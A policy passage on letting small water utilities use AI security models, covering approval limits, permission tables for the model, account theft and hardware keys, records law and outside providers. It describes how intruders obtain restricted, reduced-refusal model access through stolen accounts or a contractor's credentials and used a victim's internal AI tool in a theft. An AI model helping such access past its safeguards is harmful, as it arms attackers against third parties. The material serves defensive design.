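The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each risky step. For example, OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to keep humans involved in high-impact findings and fixes. CISA and its partners list safety, reliability and trust among the benefits of human involvement, but give no measurements of how well human approvers perform.

Approval reduces the share of harmful actions only if the approver rejects harmful ones more often than harmless ones. In an invented example, the model proposes 100 actions, five of which would do harm.

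| Approver | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Harmful share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action goes ahead | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| An expert who stops four of the harmful ones and five of the harmless ones | 1 | 90 | 1% |
| A lay operator who can't tell them apart and approves 95% | 4.75 | 90.25 | 5% |
| A lay operator who can't tell them apart and approves half | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% |

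The cautious operator in the last row prevents half of the harm but also loses half of the useful work, the same result as deciding at random.

A real operator would do somewhat better than a coin toss, but might also trust the model too much. In Bono's email trial, even professional analysts were more likely to miss a threat if an AI agent had wrongly cleared it than if they worked without the agent. Approving changes to equipment is a different task, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

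The only reliable effect of a lay operator's approval is that, after an outage, the model's supplier can point to a log showing that the operator agreed to the change. The Australian guidance sensibly asks organizations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but responsibility should fall on whoever is able to judge the change. If a supplier asks a plant operator to approve a change to a "write permission on port 44818", the supplier has effectively made the decision, because the operator can't judge what the change would do.

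The operator can judge timing and physical consequences very well. Whether the Elm Street pump can be off for an hour this morning, for example, depends on the tower's level, the day's demand and whether the fire department plans to flush hydrants, all of which the operator knows better than any expert. A tool should ask the operator about these matters and send the technical question to someone else. It should also ask rarely. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and a stream of approval requests could have the same effect.

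### Alternatives to a yes-or-no button

Making actions reversible requires the least from a lay user. Some network equipment can undo a change automatically unless someone confirms it within, say, ten minutes. If a new firewall rule cuts off the tank's level reading, the reading comes back without the operator doing anything. This works well for settings, but a twenty-year-old controller is unlikely to have such a feature, and a device that has crashed can't undo anything. Restoring a setting also doesn't reverse physical effects. If the tank has overflowed or the pipes have lost pressure, the town may still need a boil-water notice.

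Testing on a copy keeps any damage away from the live system. The copy can be a spare controller or a *digital twin*, a software imitation of the plant. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that US national laboratories provide digital twins of control systems for developers to test defensive tools on. A federal health research program is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building digital twins of whole hospitals. A town can't afford its own copy, but many towns use the same few types of controller, so they could all share one.

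A manufacturer is the obvious host for such a copy. *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water* (Constantin, 2026) lists Rockwell Automation, whose controllers were the ones in the FBI's July reports, among the founding partners of Anthropic's program for critical infrastructure. When the program began in October, it was unclear how the partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. Even a good copy reproduces only what its builders knew about, so it will leave out the modem if nobody recorded it.

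A remote expert, perhaps at an outside provider, can recognize a dangerous command but doesn't know the plant's current condition, such as whether a pump is out for repair. The expert and the operator therefore need to approve plant changes together. Joint approval is slow and may be unavailable at night.

For an operator who can't assess requests one at a time, the best foundation is a fixed list of permitted actions, combined with automatic undo for the settings on the list and joint approval for the few changes that fall outside it. A competent expert decides in advance what is safe for a type of device, and software refuses everything else. The list needs upkeep, since the Australian guidance warns that incomplete or outdated lists can leave an agent with more access than anyone intended. It will also block some useful actions that the expert didn't foresee.

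### Permissions for the example utility

The utility could start with the following permissions. The computer that displays the tank level counts as plant equipment, even though it is in the office.

| Action | Office computers | Plant equipment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents and saved configurations | Allowed | Allowed, from copies the operator uploads | Nothing reaches the equipment |
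| Listen to traffic | Allowed | Allowed once the contractor has set up a one-way copy | It can reveal unrecorded devices without sending them anything |
| Probe devices | Allowed at set times, from a fixed list of the town's own addresses | Forbidden | A frozen laptop can restart, but a frozen controller may stop the pump |
| Run an exploit as a test | Forbidden | Forbidden | Nobody at the utility could deal with a test that went wrong |
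| Change settings | A short list, each with automatic undo | The model writes the steps, an outside expert checks them, and the contractor carries them out with the operator present | The operator can watch the pump and the tank during the change |
| Install patches | Left to the computers' own automatic updates | The model drafts the work order | Plant updates need a compatibility test first |
| Change safety equipment, activity logs or its own permissions | Forbidden | Forbidden | A mistake here would disable the means of catching other mistakes |

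The fixed list of addresses the model may probe also keeps it within OpenAI's rule that customers may assess only systems they own or have explicit authority to test. Without the list, a mistyped digit in an address could send a scan to a neighboring business.

Checking whether the well's modem accepts connections from the internet is technically a probe. The contractor should do it, with a single connection attempt while the operator stands by the pump. This adds little risk, because strangers' scanning programs already try any address they can reach.

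Because the model may not probe the plant, it will miss some flaws and any device that sends no traffic while the model monitors the network. The operator can find some of what it missed by walking through the plant with the device list.

A good record is weak evidence for loosening these permissions later if it covers only a few actions. The Australian guidance recommends giving agents more independence in stages as experience accumulates, but a small utility gains very little experience. If the model makes 20 changes to office settings without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, because at that rate 20 successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. A supplier with thousands of customers could measure the rate far more accurately and should publish it for each type of action.

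### What the limits cost during an attack

The model's limited permissions delay the response to an attack. Suppose the utility has put the well's modem behind a protected gateway, and at 2 a.m. the gateway's records show an unfamiliar computer connecting to the controller. The model can only wake the operator, who has to drive to the well. If the drive takes 40 minutes, the attacker has that long to alter the pump's program or set a new password.

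CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a November 30 alert, reports numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of an attack, including against local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA found that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the techniques or the flaws that attackers exploit. Removing the modem from the open internet beforehand therefore still works, and it prevents more harm than any reaction at 2 a.m. could.

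For the attacks that remain, CISA advises organizations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". The example utility could prepare one such action for the well, a command that makes the gateway refuse all incoming connections but still lets the tank readings out. The contractor and the operator would test it on an ordinary weekday to make sure the pump keeps running.

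A usable rule is that the model may give that command itself only where a false alarm does little harm. An example with invented numbers shows why. Assume a 5% chance each year of an attack in which a fast response would prevent 40 units of harm, so that acting at once prevents 2 units a year on average. Assume also that the model raises two false alarms a year. If each one does 3 units of harm because the operator loses the tank readings and has to drive out, automatic action does 6 units of harm a year and isn't worth having. If a false alarm leaves the readings alone and only locks out the contractor until morning, it might do half a unit of harm, or 1 unit a year for both, and automatic action is worth having.

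The tool would first phone the operator and ask, "Are you or your contractor connected to the Elm Street well right now?" If the answer is no, or if nobody answers within ten minutes, the model would give the command to shut off remote access. The gateway should accept no other command from the model, so that an attacker who took control of it could do nothing to the well except lock people out of remote access.

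Blocking the connection stops further tampering but doesn't repair what the attacker has already changed. To recover, the operator needs the backup of the pump's program and practice in running the pump by hand. The water in the tower normally allows time to use both. Hospitals have much less time because cutting off a ward's network can itself interrupt care. Doctors and nurses would therefore have to help decide which connections a model may cut, and rehearse working without those connections.

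## Stolen accounts and leaked findings

The safeguards on live systems work no matter who is typing, but most other safeguards assume the person signed in is the one the AI company approved. An intruder who signs in as the plant operator has the operator's verified status, and the model may have no way to tell them apart.

### What an intruder gains

| What the intruder gets | Who is most at risk | When the danger ends |
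|---|---|---|
| A model that refuses less | Strangers whom the intruder attacks with its help | When someone closes the account or locks the intruder out |
| The town's list of unfixed weaknesses | The town | When the town has fixed the weaknesses on the list |
| Tools connected to the model | The town, and anyone else those tools can reach | When someone disconnects the tools or locks the intruder out |

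How much an intruder gains from a model that refuses less depends on what other models the intruder could use. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so access meant for sorting and checking flaws helps an intruder less than access meant for writing exploits. This is another reason not to give a small operator access meant for writing exploits.

The list is more useful to someone who wants to attack this particular town. It names the Elm Street well, describes how to reach the pump's controller and shows which flaws will remain until the town buys new equipment. Changing the password doesn't delete a copy that has already been taken, and if a patch takes 110 days to install, the copy stays useful for months.

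The companies apply their strictest account rules to customers whose models refuse fewer requests, because misuse of that access can hurt people who are not customers. But the utility's list of findings is just as sensitive if it made the list using a standard model on an account with an ordinary password. A security tool should therefore require strong sign-in as soon as an account holds findings, regardless of what the model refuses.

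### Why small operators are a likely way in

A criminal who wants verified access needs only one account, so they can look for the least protected customer. At the example utility, the operator, the town clerk and the contractor might share a login to save money. The operator might use the same password on a fishing forum, and a breach of the forum would expose it. The previous contractor might still know the password, because changing it means telling everyone who shares it. If a contractor looks after several towns, one infected laptop could give a criminal access to all their accounts.

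Nobody has published figures on how common these habits are among small operators with AI accounts, but similar lapses have let intruders into infrastructure before. A 2021 advisory from CISA and other US agencies describes a former employee of a Kansas water facility who used unrevoked credentials to access one of its computers remotely and tried, unsuccessfully, to threaten the water's safety. Investigators traced the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack to an old, unused account that still worked.

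### Evidence of theft and misuse

Criminals already trade in AI accounts. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026), who works for the sign-in software company Okta, describes how they hijack accounts, exploit free trial credits and resell the access at a profit. The security company Rapid7 also found stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys on sale. Some of the cheap access comes from abused promotional offers, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, so the size of this market is a poor measure of theft.

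Okta also examined stolen data posted on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. Gizmodo reports that the data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It included *session tokens*, which a browser stores after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Anyone who copies a valid token can use the account without a password or a second proof of identity. Okta found that 1,843 tokens had not expired when the data appeared. This is evidence that thieves can get into accounts with stolen tokens. Few of the tokens' owners probably had verified security access, so it isn't evidence that thieves have taken many accounts with that access.

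Outsiders have reportedly used at least one restricted security model, Claude Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that person's access helped the group get in. Bloomberg reported that the group kept using the model but not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

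David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had chosen. Programs for small operators will include many more organizations, most with weaker security.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The clearest case of intruders using a victim's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

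The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarizes Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code during interviews for a fake job. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used those systems to start the theft.

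Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Neither the newspaper accounts nor Segal's comments explain what the tool was allowed to do, so they don't show whether the theft would have failed without it. Binance is also very different from a small utility. The case still supports connecting a model to as little as possible, because an intruder may be able to use anything the model can access.

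The June break-in also shows the limits of resetting a password. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance replaced the engineer's computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's duties and colleagues. After a theft at the utility, the town should assume that an attacker knows every open finding. The tool should then move any weakness the intruder could reach to the top of the list, even if it ranked low before.

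Segal pointed out that an employee who is tricked during a job search has a reason to keep quiet about it. A plant operator who has typed a password into a fake page may also keep quiet, for fear of blame. The town can reduce this problem at no cost by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports a mistake like this.

### How many accounts thieves could take

Suppose a program has 10,000 approved users and thieves take over 0.5% of the accounts each year. Both numbers are invented.

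| Approved users | Stolen accounts a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 50 | Almost certain |

Each user has a 1 in 200 chance of having their account stolen in a year and could reasonably consider this a small risk, but the company running the program should expect 50 thefts a year. Even if better sign-in security prevented nine in ten of them, five a year would remain, so the program also needs safeguards that work after a theft.

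The speed of detection matters as much as the number of thefts. If each thief keeps an account for 30 days, thieves control about four of the 50 accounts on average. If someone notices each theft within three days, the average falls to 0.4.

Account theft alone can justify withholding exploit code from small operators, even if every customer the company approved is honest. If thieves use each stolen account for 30 days, they control only about 0.04% of the program's account time. But if a thief sends 25 times as many requests a day as an honest user, about 1% of all requests come from thieves. In the earlier example, giving exploit code to a lay user did slightly more harm than good at 1%.

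### Hardware keys and OpenAI's rules

A hardware security key stores a secret that never leaves the device. When the user signs in, the key checks that the website is the real one before it responds, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks on its users' accounts, while none of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. This is strong evidence that keys protect against fake login pages, but they do not protect a session that has already begun, so malware on the operator's computer can still steal the session token.

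OpenAI has tightened its rules for individuals in stages. In April, its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) described a mode that replaces passwords with security keys or *passkeys* (sign-in credentials stored on a device). Individuals using the company's most capable and permissive security models would have to turn this mode on from June 1. At that point, a passkey stored in software was enough.

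OpenAI then announced a stricter rule requiring individuals in the program to have a physical key from September 1. Those without one would return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Yubico (2026), which sells the keys, announced on September 1 that the requirement had taken effect. But OpenAI's current help page gives existing individual users until October 1. Perhaps new applicants had to comply in September and existing users got another month.

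In April, OpenAI said organizations could instead declare that their *single sign-on*, one login that opens all of an organization's services, resists phishing. OpenAI requires organizations to enforce single sign-on for Daybreak Red, the level for penetration testing. Its onboarding guide lists no such requirement for Blue, the level the example utility would apply for. A lone researcher may therefore face a stricter sign-in rule than a town that holds a list of weaknesses in its water system.

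The town can't adopt the rule for individuals because Advanced Account Security is unavailable for enterprise-managed accounts, but it could require hardware keys in its own single sign-on settings. OpenAI should make that requirement a condition of Blue access for organizations too, and its subsidy should cover the keys. A pack of two cost $68 at launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*, so paying for the keys is a small obstacle compared with setting them up.

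### When one person holds the key

Strong sign-in makes it easier for the rightful owner to get locked out. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that this sign-in mode turns off recovery by email and text message. A user who loses every sign-in method needs a *recovery key*, a single-use code, and must then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the login, so a user without a recovery key may lose the account for good.

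The wait is harmless on an ordinary day but could do damage during an attack. If the operator began recovery when the well pump stopped, the account would reopen about when a tower like Braham's ran dry. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* also lists emergency access among the drawbacks of hardware keys, along with the cost of managing and replacing them.

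Turning email recovery back on would be a poor solution for this utility, because several people may read the town's mailbox and anyone who broke into it could take over the AI account. A spare key is safer. Suppose the operator has a 5% chance of losing a key in a given year. If a second key is kept in the town hall safe and has the same, independent chance of going missing, the town would lose both in about one year in 400. A spare kept on the operator's key ring is little help, because both keys would probably be lost together.

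OpenAI requires individuals to register at least two sign-in methods, but the second can be a passkey on the operator's phone. This helps the town if the operator loses a key, but less if the operator suddenly falls ill or resigns. An organization's account with two administrators, each with their own key, suits the town better because either can restore or remove the other's access. The second administrator could be the town clerk, who needs neither security training nor reduced-refusal access for this role.

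A small operator should accept the risk of a lockout as long as the plant can run without the account. In a lockout, the town would lose advice and some records, while a thief could use the account to attack the pump. The town clerk should try the spare key once a year, because an untested key may not work.

### What the other defenses leave open

| Defense | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Work for the utility |
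|---|---|---|---|
| API keys tied to one project | Use of one project's key to reach security access in another | Anyone who copies the key can use that project until the key expires or someone deletes it | None if the utility has no software that calls the model |
| Network allowlist (a list of internet addresses that may connect) | Use of a stolen key from anywhere else | An intruder working through the town's own computers | Updating the list when the town's address changes |
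| Single sign-on | Forgotten accounts, because closing one login closes them all | One stolen login opens every connected service | Closing the logins of people who leave |
| Reduced refusals off by default | A thief getting them from the account of someone who never needed them | Theft of an approved user's or administrator's account | Choosing one or two approved users |
| Monitoring by the AI company | Long, obvious misuse of the model | A thief who quietly reads the findings | Responding when the company reports a problem |

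The default setting protects against theft only if the thief can't change it. A thief with the clerk's account can't get past OpenAI's administrator control, but one with the operator's account can turn on Daybreak in Codex. If a town on Anthropic's Team plan has ten users, all ten have access with reduced refusals, so at the invented rate of theft, the town's chance of losing at least one such account rises from 0.5% to about 5% a year.

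API keys are easy to steal and use because they are plain text and work without a person signing in. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit, a key stolen at a random moment has about three and a half days left on average. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a replacement for these keys that issues short-lived credentials after checking with the customer's own sign-in system. This replacement is safer but harder to set up. The example utility has no software that needs to call the model, so its best default is to have no API key.

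IP allowlists suit a company with a fixed office connection, and OpenAI requires one by default for calls to GPT-6 Cyber through its API. A small town's internet provider may change the town's IP address without notice, which would lock out the operator, so an allowlist is a reasonable addition only if the contractor can arrange a fixed address. An allowlist also restricts only where requests come from, not which systems the model may work on.

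Only monitoring can catch an intruder who has passed the other defenses. Anthropic requires customers in its program to let it keep their data, with some exemptions, so it can look for misuse. A thief who asks for exploits against a hundred strangers' systems should stand out, but one who opens the findings page once looks just like the operator. A thief's violations might also cause the town to lose its account just when it needs help.

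OpenAI's Advanced Account Security sends an email after each login. At the utility, that email could sit unread until the contractor's next visit. After a login from a new device, the tool should also phone a second person, the clerk, with just one question, "Did your operator just sign in from a new computer?" The clerk can find out by calling the operator.

If the answer is no, OpenAI advises deleting the API keys, logging out of all sessions and contacting support. Logging out is needed because a stolen session token may keep working after a password change. A single button that does all of this and disconnects the model's tools would suit a small operator better than a help page, since its effects are easy to undo after a false alarm.

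### Limiting the model to systems the town owns

OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't describe any check that a customer owns each system or has permission to test it, and a thief will ignore the rule requiring ownership or permission. If the tool worked only on systems the town had registered, a stolen account would be much less useful for attacking anyone else.

To register a website, the contractor could add a code from the AI company to the site's public address record. For an office computer, the contractor could install a small program that identifies the computer to the tool. For the well's modem, the cellular company could confirm that the line is billed to the town. A twenty-year-old controller shouldn't have a code put on it, but the installer or manufacturer could confirm its serial number. The contractor would do most of this once, and the operator would never have to judge whether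 a request was dangerous.

Control of a device is weak proof of ownership. The July attackers had locked out the owners, so they would have passed a test based only on who could change the device. For plant equipment, the AI company should also require a record from someone else, such as the cellular company's bill. It should notify both administrators and wait two days before accepting a new system, so that a thief can't immediately add someone else's pump. The AI company also needs to repeat the checks, because internet addresses can pass to new customers.

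The limit works well when the model acts through a tool that connects to the target, because software can compare the address with the list. It works poorly for written answers, because a thief can copy an exploit written for the town's type of controller and use it on any other town with the same type. Checking ownership can therefore complement withholding exploit code but can't replace it.

It also does little to protect the town, since the systems on the list are the town's own. The utility depends on the narrow permissions described earlier to protect those.

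With the invented numbers above, 50 stolen accounts that work on any system could threaten thousands of organizations. Ownership checks would limit the connected tools to systems registered to the 50 victims. Nobody has published a trial showing how much this reduces misuse or how many honest customers it delays. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic could start with the connected tools, where the check is easiest to enforce.

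### Where the findings are kept

A thief needs only one copy of the findings, and copies exist in more places than the operator may realize. The AI company stores the conversation, the tool stores the list, the contractor has a copy, and a printed work order may hang in the pump house.

Under *zero data retention*, the AI company does not keep a customer's requests and answers after processing them. An organization must request this separately from Daybreak approval. Anthropic requires data to be kept, and the records that help it catch a thief also describe the town's weaknesses. For a small operator that has no one to watch its own account, the monitoring is probably worth the risk of keeping those records. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep this data in cloud storage they control, but the example utility has nobody to run it.

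Encryption makes the stored list of findings unreadable without the right key, which protects it if someone steals a laptop or backup disk that is switched off. It doesn't stop an intruder who has signed in as the operator, because the service decrypts the findings for anyone using the account. Limiting what the account displays is therefore more useful against account theft.

The three-action screen already helps with this. The tool could show those three actions after an ordinary login but require another touch of the hardware key before it opens the full list. A thief with a stolen session token would then see only three of the 32 weaknesses. The tool should also direct the contractor to sign in to read the list, because an emailed copy could remain in an inbox for years. When a check confirms that a weakness is gone, the tool should remove the technical details from the everyday display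 and keep only a dated record of the repair.

### Whether a town must release its findings

A town government is subject to its state's public-records law, so a resident, a journalist or an attacker posing as either could ask for the findings. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not towns.

Many state public records laws have exceptions for security records, but the wording varies. Texas exempts reports on the vulnerability of computer networks. California allows an agency to withhold an information security record if releasing it would reveal vulnerabilities in, or increase the potential for an attack on, the agency's information technology systems. In Minnesota, the responsible official has to determine that release would be likely to substantially jeopardize security. The California and Minnesota tests depend on the particular record, so someone has to examine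 it and justify withholding it. A clerk who doesn't know what a list of findings is for might release it by mistake.

The federal Critical Infrastructure Information Act protects some information that organizations voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security, but it doesn't generally cover the town's own copy. State rules often require public bodies to keep records for a set time, so the town can't simply delete everything. A privately owned water company or a community bank usually has no such duty to the public, though its regulator may ask to see the findings.

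The findings can leak more easily through council meetings. A request for money to replace the controller may have to go to the council, and council papers are usually public. The page for the council should therefore give the cost and the possible effect on the water supply but leave out the controller's name, address and flaw. Where state law allows, the council can discuss those details in a closed session.

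Residents still have a legitimate interest in knowing whether their town leaves serious problems unfixed. By default, the tool could produce a detailed record marked as security information and a summary for release that gives the number of open findings, how long they have been open and how much the repairs would cost. The town's lawyer should approve the marking once, before the first scan, because a label alone doesn't make a record exempt. The clerk could then safely release the summary when someone requests the records.

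## Having an outside provider run the model

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on someone at the utility who can check a finding, approve a change or respond to an alert at night. A managed security provider can do much of this work for a fee. The provider holds the account with the AI company and has its own staff run the model, and the utility gets a short list of checked findings or a finished repair.

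### How the arrangement works

The table follows the example utility through one round, using the numbers from the invented scan.

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the scope | The town and the provider | A contract that lists the town's systems and forbids the provider to probe plant equipment |
| Gather information | The operator and the contractor | A walk through the plant that turns up the modem, and copies of the device settings |
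| Run the model | An analyst at the provider | 29 findings, of which 20 are false |
| Validate | The analyst, on the provider's test equipment | 8 findings, of which 1 is false |
| Check by hand | The analyst | 7 true findings, grouped into 3 actions |
| Fix | The provider on office computers; the contractor and the operator in the plant | Changed settings, or a control until a patch exists |
| Confirm | The provider from outside, the operator at the pump | A blocked connection and a pump that still runs |

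The operator never sees the 20 false findings or any exploit code. The provider can also afford things the town can't, such as a secondhand controller that matches the one at the well and can crash without doing harm.

Much of the saving comes from checking a flaw once for many customers. Suppose 50 of the provider's 200 customers use the same controller. If an analyst needs four hours to check a reported flaw in it, that is less than five minutes per customer. Someone still has to find out at each site whether an attacker can reach the controller. And if the analyst wrongly dismisses a real flaw, all 50 customers are left with it.

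Under the differential access framework, outside providers are the preferred route because they can start sooner. Operators of old, isolated equipment would have to rebuild parts of their networks and hire people who understand AI before they could use the models themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon add that a provider already has many customers, so improving its existing tools helps all of them at once. But they doubt that the market will do this unaided, because security vendors have little incentive to build products for small, scattered customers. They suggest that governments create demand by committing to buy, for their own networks, tools that meet set standards.

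The arrangement also reduces the number of accounts that can be stolen. At the hypothetical theft rate of 0.5% a year, 200 utilities with one account each would lose one account a year on average, while a provider with 20 analysts would lose one every ten years. The analysts are professionals who can use exploit code safely, so the case for giving them reduced-refusal access is much stronger than for a plant operator. However, a single stolen analyst account may expose the findings for all 200 utilities.

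### What insurers' claims show

The nearest established service is *managed detection and response* (MDR), in which a provider's staff watch a customer's computers around the clock and step in when they see an intruder. A provider running a security model would also look for weaknesses before an attack. MDR's record is still worth examining, mainly because both services supply trained outsiders to customers who lack trained staff of their own. Most of the evidence on MDR comes from companies that sell it or insure against attacks.

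At-Bay, which sells both insurance and managed detection and response (MDR), analyzes more than 100,000 policy years of claims in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). A gang called Akira drove a 53% surge in ransomware claims in the second half of 2025. Of its victims, 60% had leading *endpoint detection* software, which runs on each computer and flags or blocks suspicious activity. According to At-Bay, the only victims that avoided full encryption of their files had both this software and MDR staff watching it. No customer of At-Bay's own MDR service filed an Akira claim in 2025.

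The explanation is plausible because two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on weekends, and many went from break-in to encryption within hours or minutes. An overnight alert is therefore of little use to an organization where nobody checks until morning.

These figures are weaker evidence for MDR than they appear. At-Bay reports that every victim that escaped encryption had MDR, but not how many victims with MDR had their files encrypted. How much the absence of Akira claims shows depends on how many customers had bought the service. If Akira hit one policyholder in 1,000 that year, a service with 1,000 customers would have a 37% chance of seeing no claims even if its monitoring did nothing.

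A rate that low is realistic because serious incidents are rare. Daniel Woods, a researcher who has worked with claims data from the insurer Coalition, found that about 1,500 of its 100,000 customers have an incident each year, according to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*. The other 98.5% avoid one. At-Bay advertises an "incident avoidance rate" of 99.999% for its MDR, but measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 customers would require an enormous customer base, so the figure probably counts something smaller, such as devices or alerts.

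Coalition's claims analysis offers a more direct comparison. Businesses with managed detection and response (MDR) had half the median response time of other businesses and had fewer and less serious incidents (Dark Reading's *Insurers Use Claims Data to Recommend Cybersecurity Technologies*). Coalition offers policyholders a premium credit for using such services.

The security company Sophos, which sells MDR, paid the research firm Vanson Bourne to study 282 insurance claims by 232 organizations with 50 to 3,000 employees. Sophos' *Quantifying ROI* reports that organizations with MDR had the most predictable recovery times after ransomware. All 232 had been attacked and had filed a claim, so the study can't show whether MDR makes an attack less likely. Vanson Bourne (2025) describes the project as 400 interviews in Britain, which doesn't match Sophos' count. Perhaps only some interviewees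 had made a claim that fitted the analysis.

| Evidence | Who paid | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-Bay | At-Bay, which sells insurance and MDR | Akira victims with and without MDR | No count of MDR customers, or of those whose files Akira encrypted |
| Coalition, via Dark Reading | Coalition, which sells insurance | Policyholders with and without MDR | Buyers may differ from other policyholders |
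| Sophos | Sophos, which sells MDR | Claims by users of three kinds of protection | Everyone in the study had made a claim |

### Why buyers of security services differ from others

The main problem with all three comparisons is *selection*. Organizations choose whether to buy MDR, and those that do may have been safer to begin with. An organization that pays for round-the-clock monitoring probably also installs its patches and closes old accounts. A premium credit strengthens the effect because it attracts customers who take their insurer's recommendations seriously.

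An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose careful organizations have a 1% chance of an incident each year, careless ones have a 3% chance, and MDR prevents none of them. If 80% of MDR buyers are careful, compared with 30% of everyone else, the incident rate is 1.4% for buyers and 2.4% for the others. The buyers' rate is about 42% lower, and a seller could advertise that difference as the benefit of the service.

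Selection can also hide a benefit of MDR. Some organizations buy it just after an attack, or because they know their systems are weak, so they may have more incidents than organizations without it even if the service helps.

Choosing at random who gets the service would solve this, but Woods told Team Cymru that "no one wants to be in the control group". He also pointed out that the effect of a security control depends on who manages it and how they set it up, whereas every patient given an injection gets the same dose. Incidents are also rare, so a trial would need roughly 3,100 organizations in each group for a full year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in incidents from 1.5% a year to 0.75%.

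A trial that measured repairs instead of attacks could be far smaller. If 20% of utilities normally closed an exposed device within three months and a provider's help raised that to 40%, about 80 utilities in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial could also use a waiting list, as the experiments with security warnings did, so that every utility eventually got help.

None of the insurers' evidence concerns organizations as small as the example utility. At-Bay's lowest band includes every company with revenue below $25 million. The average cost of a ransomware claim in that band rose 40% in 2025, to $422,000, and At-Bay attributes part of the worsening among small companies to their weaker tools and lack of specialists. This supports the view that small organizations need help, but it doesn't show that outside providers help them effectively.

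The only figure from water utilities is about coaching. Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, cites a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which utilities working with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security program as those working alone. Completing a program does not necessarily make a utility harder to attack, and the utilities that accepted a coach may have been more motivated from the start. Cleaveland also chairs a consortium of university clinics that provide this kind of help. Still, the result fits the experience with security warnings, where many owners received good instructions but did not act on them.

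### What an outside analyst doesn't know

Providers concentrate their analysts in a *security operations center*, a room or an online team that receives alarms from many networks. For a study published in 2022, University of Oxford researchers surveyed 20 practitioners in such centers and interviewed 21. Those surveyed said their tools produced many false positives that people had to check by hand. According to the interviews, most of these alarms came from tools correctly detecting something unusual that the organization had an innocent reason for.

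Samples of about 20 people are too small to establish a false-alarm rate, but they do show that an outside provider lacks the operator's knowledge of what is happening on site. Suppose the provider sees an unfamiliar laptop connect to the gateway in front of the well's controller at 6 a.m. The laptop could belong to an intruder, or to the installer, whom the operator has asked to come before the morning peak in demand. Neither the model nor an analyst 500 miles away can tell which, but the operator knows immediately.

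The cheapest remedy is a shared calendar in which the operator notes visits, planned outages and new equipment. For anything not on the calendar, the analyst needs a number to call that someone will answer. This arrangement suits lay users well because they can answer questions about the plant, such as "Is your installer at the well this morning?", without security training.

### What it costs, and who has to do the work

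Round-the-clock monitoring is too expensive for one small town. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five people once holidays are included. At a hypothetical $150,000 per person, that costs $750,000 a year. Split among 200 utilities, it comes to $3,750 each, not including the model or visits to the plant.

That price assumes that one analyst on duty can handle all the alarms. If each utility produces one alarm a day and each alarm takes ten minutes, the provider has more than 33 hours of work for every 24 hours of staffed time. It can double the staff and charge $7,500, or it can let its analysts skim the alarms. A town comparing two quotes can't tell which choice each provider has made, so it should ask how many customers each analyst covers on a night shift.

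A provider also has less reason than the town to prevent a breach, because the town suffers most of the damage. A refund clause, under which the provider pays the town a sum *R* after a breach, gives the provider more reason to prevent one. But security depends on the town's work too, and a large refund gives the town less reason to do its part.

Suppose a breach would cost the town $400,000. Careful work by the provider costs the provider $5,000 a year and lowers the chance of a breach by two percentage points. Keeping the device list current costs the town $3,000 a year in staff time and lowers the chance by one point. Both efforts are worth more than they cost, since they save $8,000 and $4,000 a year on average. If neither side can observe the other's effort and each considers only its own money, then

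the provider makes the effort if 0.02R > 5,000, so R must be above $250,000

the town makes the effort if 0.01(400,000 − R) > 3,000, so R must be below $100,000

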